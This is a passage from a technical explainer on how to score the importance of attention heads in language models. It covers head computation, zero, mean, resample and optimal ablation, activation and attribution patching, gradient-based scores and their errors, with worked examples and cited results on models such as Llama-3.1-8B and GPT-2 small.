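# Finding the attention heads that matter: head importance, head pruning and selection without labels

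## What an attention head does and what it means for one to matter

A large language model predicts text one piece at a time. Most current models are transformers, a neural network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one place in the text to another. A model contains hundreds or thousands of them, and for a given task many can be removed with little loss, while a few are vital. Methods for finding the vital heads start from what a head computes, but they use different definitions of importance.

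### The computation inside one head

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model Meta released in 2024, each vector holds 4,096 numbers. Every layer has an attention part, in which the heads work in parallel, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

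Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$, after a normalisation step. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

These vectors are short, 128 numbers each in Llama-3.1-8B. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ measures how well the two match. A softmax function then turns the matches into positive weights that sum to 1:

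$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i^\top k_m/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

The sum stops at position $i$ because a language model is not allowed to use later tokens. The divisor is $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of components in a key. If the components of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With 128 components, typical scores would then have a magnitude of about 11, and the softmax would put almost all the weight on one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this makes the gradients too small for effective training. The division keeps the typical magnitude near 1. Most recent models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that the distance between two tokens affects their score.

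The head output is the weighted average of the values:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

Finally, the output matrix $W_O$ maps this short vector back to full width, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

The unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. If each word is one token and a head's query at "cabinet" matches the key vectors of nouns, especially those that could be the subject, its scaled scores for the five tokens might be 0, 3, 0, 0 and 1. The softmax then gives "keys" a weight of 0.78, "cabinet" 0.11 and each of the other words 0.04. If the value vectors hold +1 for a plural noun, −1 for a singular noun and 0 for anything else, the head's output at "cabinet" contains 0.78 − 0.11 = 0.67. The head has moved the information that the subject is plural three words forward, to the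 position where the model predicts the verb.

In an attention head, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where the information comes from, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies and how it writes it. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two pairs are separable, and many scoring methods examine only one of them.

### Why each head can have its own score

Vaswani and colleagues described the last step differently: stack the outputs of all $H$ heads in a layer into one long vector, then multiply by one large output matrix. That sounds as if the heads lost their identity. Elhage and colleagues cut the large matrix into one block of columns per head, which shows that the result is a plain sum:

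$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ \vdots \\ r^H \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h\, r^h$$

The update of a whole layer, in the form that Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, use for current models, is then

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{l,h}\, r_l^h + \mathrm{mlp}_l$$

where $\mathrm{mlp}_l$ is the result of the feed-forward part. Deleting one head subtracts exactly one term from the middle sum. The other heads in the same layer read the same input as before, so their terms do not change. Everything downstream does: the feed-forward part and all later layers receive a different input and respond to it in nonlinear ways. A researcher can therefore give each head its own score, but the scores of two heads need not add up to the effect of removing both.

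The formula also implies that a head must be removed before the output matrix mixes the heads. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found existing code that removed it after the mixing, by zeroing a head-sized slice of the vector that the attention part returns. That slice contains a little of every head. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, an older model with 144 heads, the effects measured this way had a correlation of 0.057 with those from the correct procedure, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. The mistake can't be seen in the output, because the faulty code also produces a ranking of 144 "heads".

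### How many heads there are, and what they share

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total, and a 405-billion-parameter model with 126 layers of 128 heads, or 16,128 in total. Testing the smaller model with each head removed in turn takes 1,024 passes over the test data. Testing it with every pair removed would take more than half a million, so nobody searches all combinations.

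Groups of those 1,024 heads share keys and values. While a model writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the key-value cache and has to load them again for every new token. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) proposed grouped-query attention to reduce this loading. The method divides the query heads of a layer into groups, and the heads in each group share one set of keys and values. Using a single group gives multi-query attention, and using as many groups as heads gives the original design. In tests on T5-XXL, a text-to-text model, eight groups reduced the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score fell from 47.2 to 47.1. A single group took 0.24 seconds and scored 46.6. Grouping is now the usual choice in large language models, as *HydraHead* (2026) notes.

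Llama-3.1-8B has eight key-value heads per layer, so four query heads share each one. Each of the four still has its own queries, and hence its own attention weights, head output and block of the output matrix. *TransMLA* (2025) therefore writes the layer's result as a sum over all query heads, and a researcher can still remove any one of the model's 1,024 head outputs alone. Editing a key or value matrix, however, affects four heads at once. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes head-level edits as more direct in the older Llama-2-13B, which has one key-value head for every query head. Sharing also limits memory savings, because the cache shrinks only when all four heads can do without their shared keys and values. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages head scores within each group and then classifies whole groups.

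### Three meanings of "matters"

A head may matter because removing it makes the model worse at a task. Ablation tests this by replacing the head's output with something uninformative, such as zeros, and measuring how much performance drops. The result applies only to that task, that measure of performance, and the removal of that one head from an otherwise intact model.

A head matters in a second sense if an observer can read the answer from its output, for instance with a probe, a small classifier trained on the head's vectors. This test shows, without changing the model, that the information is present, but it doesn't show whether any later part of the model uses it.

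In the third sense, used in pruning, a head matters if the model no longer performs well once the head is permanently removed. This depends on which other heads have already been removed, whether the model is trained further afterwards, and the range of tasks it still has to perform.

An invented example shows how far the three can differ. A model judges whether statements are true and is right 90% of the time, and an engineer tests four of its heads.

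| Head | Accuracy of a probe on the head output | Accuracy of the model without this head |
|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 90% |
| B | 51% | 62% |
| C | 70% | 89% |
| D | 70% | 89% |

Head A holds a copy of the verdict on whether the statement is true, but no later layer uses it. A probe can therefore read the verdict from A, even though removing A does not lower accuracy. Head B sits in an early layer and joins the fragments of split names, such as "Buda" and "pest". The model has not yet computed the verdict at that depth, so a probe on B does no better than guessing, but the later layers cannot retrieve the fact without the joined name. Heads C and D do the same job, so removing either one has little effect, but removing both lowers accuracy to 61%. An engineer can prune A and either C or D, but the removal scores in the table don't show that C and D can't both be pruned, because they measure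 the effect of removing one head at a time.

Similar cases occur in real models. Dutta and colleagues could tell from most heads whether a model was about to answer a mathematics problem correctly, but only a small subset of those heads were useful for changing the answer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) studies heads that fetch information from earlier in a text. Like the pair C and D, its top-ranked heads are critical as a group even where interventions on single heads show little effect. The group effect can be large. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) studied a small model that had learned to recall a code word. Removing four heads from the first layer cut its accuracy from about 0.96 to about 0.20, while removing four random others from that layer changed nothing.

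Huang ranks decodability below an intervention effect and puts a mechanistic role at the top. The ranking is a fair guide to how much a finding allows one to claim, but stronger evidence doesn't guarantee the weaker kinds, since head B has a large effect and no decodable information. A head can also pass both of the lower tests without its role being explained. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) removed five heads from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and the log-probability of correct answers in clock-time arithmetic fell by 1.875, which leaves the right answer with roughly 15% of its former probability. Task information could be decoded from the selected heads, and restoring the leading head at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage. But this head carried something broad about the prompt rather than a separable instruction to "add".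 When Quirke copied its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, while a control copy from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338.

### Who needs to choose heads

Which sense of "matter" applies to a head depends on the purpose. Detecting false statements only requires heads whose internal signals reveal whether a statement is true. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) had models answer multiple-choice questions and compared the query of the last token with the key at the end of each option, inside a single head. Picking the option with the best match beat the model's own answers by up to 49.8 percentage points on HaluDialogue, a test of hallucinated replies in dialogue. But a head that is useful for detection does not necessarily drive the model's behaviour. In *Decodability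 is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) examined a probe for truthfulness and found that the internal features most closely aligned with it were often not the ones that changed behaviour. Features chosen with the help of activation statistics flipped the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as the most closely aligned features did.

Steering adds a vector to head outputs while the model runs, so it needs heads that affect the output. Choosing heads by readability instead can make the model less accurate. When Dutta and colleagues steered the heads from which a probe could best read correctness, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 40.8% to 23.6%. Their method, which picks heads by their predicted effect on the next token, raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by an average of 16 points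 across three models. Steering also has safety uses. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reports an experiment in which suppressing 32 heads reduced toxic output by 34–51%.

Engineers who compress models care about the third meaning, often in a milder form. For example, Yang and colleagues keep every head but restrict half of them to the first 128 and the latest 256 tokens, which halves the key-value cache at a length of 256,000 tokens and keeps 96.5% of the model's performance on average. Interpretability researchers have the hardest task, because explaining how a model produces a behaviour requires knowing both what effect a head has and what information it carries.

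### Four levels of supervision

Methods for choosing heads also differ in what someone has to supply. The most demanding methods need labelled examples, which are inputs with the correct answer attached. Dutta and colleagues grade the model's attempts against an answer key. In the main version of their method, Tulchinskii and colleagues set aside 5% of each dataset and choose the head with the highest accuracy on those questions.

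*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) needs only text that contains the right answers. The method multiplies every head's output by an adjustable number between 0 and 1, then tunes these numbers, with the rest of the model frozen, so that the model predicts a set of worked solutions as well as possible. The paper describes the method as free of external labels, in the sense that nobody has to annotate properties of each example. The solutions must still be correct, because the tuning favours whichever heads make that particular text more likely.

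The next level has only unlabelled inputs, such as questions without answers. Tulchinskii and colleagues' second procedure ranks heads by their behaviour on unlabelled questions, and they report that it recovers the best heads of the labelled procedure in every model they tried. Xu measures how varied a head's outputs are across a batch of inputs and adds this up over training. In models of around a billion parameters, general-purpose heads from the first layers fill the top of that ranking, so Xu needs a further screen to find the heads for a given task.

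The least demanding methods use only the model's weights. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) estimates from a head's matrices how strongly it implements a given operation, without running the model. Yang and colleagues look at the product $W_K^\top W_Q$, which determines which tokens a head matches with each other. If a few directions dominate this product, they class the head as one that searches the whole text. These methods use no task data, so a user interested in a particular task has to describe it in some other way, as Elhelo and Geva do by specifying the operation.

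The step that relies most on labels determines how much supervision a selection procedure needs. If someone ranks heads using unlabelled text but uses an answer key to decide how many to keep, the selection as a whole depends on labels.

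## Measuring importance by removing a head

A head's ablation score depends on the test inputs, the performance measure and what replaces the head's output. Two sweeps through the same model can rank its heads differently if they differ in any of these.

### The procedure

1. Choose inputs that call on the behaviour of interest, such as a hundred arithmetic problems or a sample of web text.
2. Choose a measure of performance and record its value for the intact model.
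3. Run the model on the same inputs again, but replace the output of one head at every token position, before the output matrix mixes it with the other heads.
4. Record the change.
5. Restore the head and repeat the test with the next one.

If the measure is a loss, which rises as the model gets worse, the importance score of head $h$ is

$$\Delta_h = L(M_{\setminus h}) - L(M)$$

where $M$ is the intact model and $M_{\setminus h}$ is the model with the head ablated. With accuracy, the subtraction runs the other way.

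*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) applied this procedure to all 16 heads of a small model before the model learned its task, while it was learning, and afterwards. At first, no removal raised the loss by as much as 0.02 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). Midway, one first-layer head stood out with a rise of 1.41 nats. At the end, removing any one first-layer head raised the loss by between 3.1 and 3.7 nats. Further training can therefore make a head's score out of date.

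*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) removes heads cumulatively in the order given by each of several rankings. All the curves must reach the same performance once no heads remain, which provides a simple check on the code.

### What to measure

Measuring loss on ordinary text requires no labels, because the next token serves as the answer. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) measured this loss on 10,000 web documents. Any head that helps with prediction scores as important by this measure, so a high score is weak evidence that the head matters for a particular skill.

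Users usually care about accuracy, but it is a coarse measure. Huang found that it loses information when the model gets almost everything wrong or almost everything right. Removing a head can make the right answer less likely on every question, but the head still scores zero if no answer changes. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for the search and accept accuracy for the final check in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024).

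Of the continuous measures, they trust the score gap most. A model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The gap, or logit difference, is

$$m = z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{wrong}}$$

Heads add their results to the residual stream, so their direct contributions to the gap between the right and wrong answers' logits roughly add up. Their effects on probability don't, because those depend on the starting gap. If only two answers compete, a head that adds 2 to the gap raises the right answer's probability from 27% to 73% when the gap was −1, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% when it was 4. The gap also grows when a change merely makes the wrong answer less likely, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two logits separately as well.

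A fourth option is to compare the ablated model's output with the intact model's output instead of with the right answers. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. This requires no labels, but it treats every change as damage, so removing a head that makes the model worse raises the divergence even though accuracy improves. With models that reason at length before they answer, the result also depends on whether the measure covers the reasoning or only the answer.

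### What takes the place of the output

Write $r_h(x)$ for the output of head $h$ on input $x$. Four replacements are common.

| Ablation | Replacement for $r_h(x)$ | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Later layers treat a zero vector as "no information" |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[r_h(x')]$ | The average output is neutral, and the reference inputs are typical |
| Resample | $r_h(x')$ for a random other input $x'$ | The output from another input does not mislead later layers |
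| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M(x; r_h = a),\, M(x)\big)$ | The constant that does the least harm is the best stand-in for "no information" |

In the last row, $M(x; r_h = a)$ is the model's prediction on $x$ when the head outputs the constant $a$, and $L$ measures how far this prediction is from the normal one.

Zero is the simplest replacement for a head's output, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model. The mean is at least typical in size and direction, though it may be a vector that the head never produces. For example, a head that outputs +1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones has a mean near 0, which it outputs for neither. Resampling always inserts a real output but adds randomness, so *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) draws one replacement per head and keeps it fixed across the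 conditions it compares.

Li and Janson compute a separate mean for each token position, from 20,000 samples. Under zero ablation, they do not ablate the first position, because it holds the same padding token in every prompt and heads may attend to it when no other token matches strongly.

### A head that always outputs the same vector

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its mean and the variation around it:

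$$r_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta_h(x)$. The difference is greatest for a head with no variation.

Suppose a model classifies statements as true or false. Its gap is the score for "true" minus the score for "false", and it outputs "true" when the gap is positive. Head A adds 3 to the gap on every input. The rest of the model contributes −1 for true statements and −5 for false ones. Half of the test statements are true.

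| Replacement for head A | Gap, true statement | Gap, false statement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 5 = −2 | 100% |
| Zero | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 5 = −5 | 50% |
| Mean | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 5 = −2 | 100% |

Suppose a head outputs 3 on every input. Zero ablation makes the head look vital, because the model then answers "false" every time. Mean ablation and resampling make it look useless, because both replace its output with the same 3.

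Both results are correct, but they apply to different purposes. The head's output carries no information about the statement, so a researcher who wants to locate the judgement can ignore the head. An engineer who deletes it gets the zero-ablation result, unless the engineer also adds the constant 3 back as a fixed term, which takes almost no extra computation.

The choice of measure matters here too. Zero ablation lowers the gap in favour of the right answer from 2 to −1 on true statements and raises it from 2 to 5 on false ones. This halves accuracy but leaves the average gap at 2, so the change does not appear in a sweep that records only the average gap.

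### Missing information and false information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement does harm. It deletes information the model needed, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, a model might use a single head to tell two inputs apart. Without that information, the best it can do is give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69, which measures what the head contributed. If the replacement comes from the other input instead, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer, and the loss is infinite and no longer measures the head's contribution.

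Optimal ablation replaces a head's output with the constant that gives the lowest loss, which keeps spoofing as small as possible. Other replacements that are independent of the input, even random ones, can't give a lower loss, because their expected loss is an average of the losses from individual constants. No formula gives the best constant, so a program has to learn it for each head. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and takes up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent.

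Spoofing appears to account for a large part of ordinary ablation scores. Li and Janson tested the 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". For the median component, replacing the output with the optimal constant did 33.0% as much damage as replacing it with the mean, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as using zeros. The methods also ranked the components differently. As a reference, Li and Janson replaced each component's output with its output on the same sentence with other names. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zeros. Zero ablation is clearly the outlier, although the reference is not the truth about the model.

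The choice of replacement may matter less for the top-ranked components. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and found that the same group ranked first for factual recall under zeros, means and swapped outputs. But in a pilot test for *Thinking Sparks!* on a small reasoning model, mean ablation often barely separated different sets of heads. The paper therefore uses zeros, and treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal.

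All these replacements can push later layers into states they never reach in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found such shifts across a wide range of methods. Some shifts are harmless because the later layers respond as they would to a normal vector. Others activate a part of the network that is normally inactive, so the measured effect is not evidence of how the model usually works. The two kinds are hard to tell apart in a model whose mechanism is unknown. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) therefore takes a pretrained model and adds pathways that have no effect on its benchmark prompts, which provides known cases for testing detection methods.

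### Patching between two prompts

Activation patching replaces a head's output with its output on a second prompt that differs from the first in one chosen respect. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A program saves the head outputs from the Louvre prompt, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one head's output with the saved version. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the head carries something that depends on the landmark. The method does not detect heads that respond equally to both prompts, such as those that register that the sentence is in English.

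The prompt with the behaviour under study is called clean and the altered one corrupted. Noising inserts a corrupted output into the clean run and tests whether the clean output was necessary. Denoising inserts a clean output into the corrupted run and tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. With $m$ for the score gap, the two effects are

$$N_h = \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{clean},\, h \leftarrow \text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}, \qquad D_h = \frac{m_{\text{corrupted},\, h \leftarrow \text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

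In both cases, 0 means the head has no effect and 1 means it alone accounts for the whole difference. If the gap is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, and noising a head lowers it from 4 to 2, then $N_h = 2/8 = 0.25$.

The two directions can give opposite answers about the same pair of heads.

| How the model uses two heads | Noising one of them | Denoising one of them |
|---|---|---|
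| It needs both | Breaks the behaviour | Has no effect |
| Either one is enough | Has no effect | Restores the behaviour |

Ordinary ablation, like noising, can miss heads that substitute for each other, and it also underrates a head when later parts of the model compensate for its loss. Denoising can make a necessary head look unnecessary. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a later neuron combines the two words and predicts "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean output is enough to repair the prediction, because that output already reflects the head's work.

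*HydraHead* applied noising to all 448 heads of Qwen3-1.7B to find those that retrieve facts from long texts. The corrupted prompts replaced the hidden answer, such as a number, with another of the same type and length. Each test held all later attention outputs at their clean values so that later heads could not compensate. This also misses heads that act only through other heads, so a second step traced those separately. When averaged over several text lengths, the scores of 29 heads were at least 0.01 and those of 407 were below 0.005. Knocking out the few highest-ranked heads made retrieval collapse, while knocking out the same number of random heads left it nearly perfect.

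The corrupted prompt needs as much thought as the measure. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different corruptions and measures can lead to different conclusions, and recommended replacing tokens with similar ones. The division in the formulas can also flip the signs of the effects if the denominator is negative. This happened in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, where Rai and Ganguly (2026) patched a transformer that classifies particle jets and their corrupted inputs scored slightly higher on average than the clean ones.

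Broad skills such as writing code may have no natural pair of prompts. For these, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, suggests zero ablation but warns that this takes the model outside its normal range.

### The cost of a full sweep

A sweep of Llama-3.1-8B evaluates the intact model once, then once more with each of its 1,024 heads removed. With 100 test questions, this takes 102,500 forward passes if the measure uses only the scores at a single position. Mean ablation adds one run over the reference text to compute the means of all heads. Patching with 100 pairs takes 102,600 passes, because each pair needs a clean run, a corrupted run and 1,024 patched ones. Learning an optimal constant for every head with the settings of *MIB* could take more than a million training steps.

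Tasks with written solutions take far more computation, since the model needs a pass for every token it writes. At 200 tokens per solution, the same 100 questions require 20.5 million passes. Batching lets the hardware run many passes together but does not reduce the arithmetic. If the text is fixed, a program can store and reuse the results of the layers below the ablated head, which saves about half the work.

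Removing many heads at once also saves computation. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) studied 1,152 heads in a model that passes internal vectors to a second model. It ran 200 tests, each with a random 5% of the heads removed, and used regression to estimate the effect of each head. With 100 questions, this took 20,000 runs of the system, compared with 115,200 for testing the heads one by one. Gradient methods save more computation by estimating all the effects together.

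### A sweep for mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, compared three ways of finding the heads that Llama-3.1-8B needs for GSM8K. All three used zero ablation and accuracy on 100 problems. The first was a single sweep that kept the five heads with the largest drops. The second removed the worst head, swept the remaining ones again, and repeated this until it had five. The third removed about 20 heads at a time in 100 trials and solved

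$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \frac{1}{2M} \lVert y - \beta_0 - \Phi x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

Here $M$ is the number of trials, $y$ lists their accuracies, $\Phi$ records which heads were missing in each, and $\beta_0$ is the baseline. The entries of $x$ are the estimated effects of the heads, and the last term pushes most of them to zero. The method assumes that few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up.

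The researchers then removed each set of five heads and tested the model on the full datasets. The intact model solved 78.5% of the GSM8K problems.

| Search method | Evaluations | Change on GSM8K (points) | Change on general benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five successive sweeps | 5,120 | −55.4 | −1.3 |
| Single sweep | 1,024 | −47.9 | −2.4 |
| Random groups | 100 | −48.4 | −1.1 |

Removing five random heads lowered performance by 6.0 points on average, so the searches clearly found heads that matter more than random ones. Successive sweeps did better than a single one, presumably because they account for the heads already removed. The figure for random groups comes from a favourable run, as the average over three runs was −40.6. It also leaves out the evaluations needed for tuning. Bair and colleagues recommend trying three numbers of trials with three group sizes, which takes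 1,800 evaluations if each combination runs separately, more than the single sweep needs.

Removing different lists of heads can cause similar damage. With 100 trials, the random groups recovered on average only a third of the single sweep's top five heads, and with 300 trials about half. This is mostly because two heads in the middle layers have large effects, while the rest of the top five have small effects that are hard to rank. Removing those two alone lowered the score by 35 points. Earlier work on arithmetic had found that one of them attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

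Replacing the five heads' outputs with their means lowered accuracy by 36.3 points, nearly as much as the 40.6 points lost with zeros, so these heads do more than supply a constant. But the five were chosen using zero ablation, so the comparison doesn't show whether a sweep with means would have led to the same five.

Removing either of two heads in the second layer lowered the mathematics score by about 81 points, far more than removing any of the five, so a sweep on mathematics alone would have put these two first. But removing them also lowered scores on the general benchmarks by 26 and 38 points, and without one of them the model often repeated a single sentence of its reasoning. Bair and colleagues therefore classed such heads as universal and took them off the list.

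## Estimating the importance of every head at once

A full sweep removes one head at a time and runs the model once for each. A gradient can approximate the effects of all these removals from a single run. Other methods also avoid testing each head separately, either by adjusting all heads together or by removing them in random groups.

### A multiplier on each head

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a multiplier $\xi_h$ in front of every head's output. The attention part of a layer then adds

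$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \xi_h\, W_O^h\, r^h$$

to the residual stream. In the intact model every multiplier is 1, and zero ablation sets one of them to 0. If the loss followed a straight line between those two points, its slope at 1 would give the effect of removal on an input $x$:

$$L(\xi_h = 0) - L(\xi_h = 1) \approx -\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_h}\right|_{\xi_h = 1}$$

The later layers receive only the product $\xi_h r_h$, so the chain rule turns this slope into a dot product, summed over token positions. The importance score is its average size:

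$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right| = \mathbb{E}_x \left| r_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial r_h(x)} \right|$$

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, starts at the loss and works backward through the layers. By the time it reaches the first layer, it has computed $\partial L/\partial r_h$ for every head. All these derivatives are computed on the same intact model, so one forward and one backward pass per input are enough for all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

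Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial. If removing a head would raise the loss by 2 on one input and lower it by 2 on another, the plain average is 0, while the average absolute value is 2. The program has to take the absolute value for each example before summing over the batch. The resulting score doesn't distinguish helpful heads from harmful ones, so the signed average is worth keeping as well.

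The researchers also divided the scores in each layer by their Euclidean norm. This makes heads comparable within a layer but hides differences between layers, because a layer of unimportant heads gets the same total weight as a layer of vital ones. Pruning heads in the order given by these scores worked better than using an order based on testing the removal of each head separately.

The gradient's straight-line estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, a head adds 6 to the score gap in favour of the right one, and everything else contributes −1. The gap is 5 with the head and −1 without it. With two answers the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-\text{gap}})$, so removing the head raises it from 0.007 to 1.313. The gradient predicts a rise of only 0.040, because the loss is almost flat when the model is already confident in the right answer. If we measure the gap instead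 of the loss, the gradient correctly predicts a change of −6. In a real model the gap isn't perfectly linear either, since later layers respond to the change, but using it avoids the error caused by the flat loss.

### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, applied the same approximation to pairs of prompts. Instead of shrinking a head's output to zero, attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing it with the output on a second prompt $x'$:

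$$\hat{A}_h = \big(r_h(x') - r_h(x)\big)^\top \frac{\partial m(x)}{\partial r_h(x)}$$

Here $m$ is the score gap or another measure of the behaviour. Replacing $r_h(x')$ with zero gives the gradient score again, apart from the sign and the absolute value. Replacing it with the head's mean output estimates the effect of mean ablation.

Each pair of prompts requires two forward passes and one backward pass, however many heads the model has. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes. On that count, 100 pairs require the equivalent of 400 forward passes, while patching every head of Llama-3.1-8B directly requires 102,600.

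In GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates were good for head outputs but bad for the whole residual stream and the first feed-forward block. A linear approximation works well for small changes, and a single head's output is usually small compared with the residual stream.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified in *AtP* two reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One arises when researchers score queries and keys separately. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes to a query barely change the attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero even if fully replacing the query would shift the head's attention elsewhere. Recomputing the softmax with the new query or key, and using gradients only for the steps after it, removes most of these errors.

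The other reason is cancellation, which can affect head outputs too. If a head raises the gap by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, its true effect is 1. Overestimating the indirect part by 11% brings the estimate down to almost zero. Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute estimates, which takes one extra backward pass per layer.

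### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, wrote the error as a second-order term plus a remainder:

$$A_h - \hat{A}_h = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}, \qquad \delta = r_h(x') - r_h(x)$$

$A_h$ is the true effect, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the measure with respect to the head's output. The main source of error was the response of the later part of the network, and curvature at the patched component itself had almost no correlation with the error.

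They tested how much correcting with this second-order term helps. The table gives the average error, as a share of the range of true effects, for the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B with the largest true effects. The five-step version splits the replacement into smaller changes and corrects each one.

| Task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
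| Predicting a larger number | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Recalling a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

A ranking can be mostly right despite errors of this size. On the name task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching recovered 19 of the 20 heads with the largest true effects. But it ranked the head with the 7th-largest true effect 27th, because it underestimated that head's effect by a factor of 4.4.

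The ratio of the second-order term to the estimate, $|\delta^\top H\delta| / (2|\hat{A}_h|)$, can flag such cases. It was 1.32 for the misplaced head. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of the flagged components had an error that large.

For heads, the correction takes more computation than patching each head directly. By Zhang and Wang's count, even one step of the correction takes two backward passes per head and prompt, while direct patching takes one forward pass and has no approximation error. After the initial estimates, Kramár and colleagues recommend measuring each component by real patching, starting with the largest estimate. An important head can rank much too low in the estimates, so users should check more heads than they need. Kramár and colleagues also patch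 random subsets of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on what the search has missed.

Direct measurements on a few prompts can also correct the estimates for new prompts. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) measured some heads on a few prompts, recorded each head's typical error, and added it to that head's average estimate on new prompts. This reduced the error of the averages by 75–79% for factual recall in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but increased it by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B. Where the correction helped, it was projected to justify its extra computation only after 500 to 2,700 prompts. With a few hundred prompts, it is better to use the same computation to measure more of the top-ranked heads.

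### Recomputing the scores after each removal

All these scores describe the intact model, and removing one head changes the gradients of the others. Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, therefore remove the lowest-scoring head, recompute all scores, and repeat. Their score multiplies three average gradient sizes:

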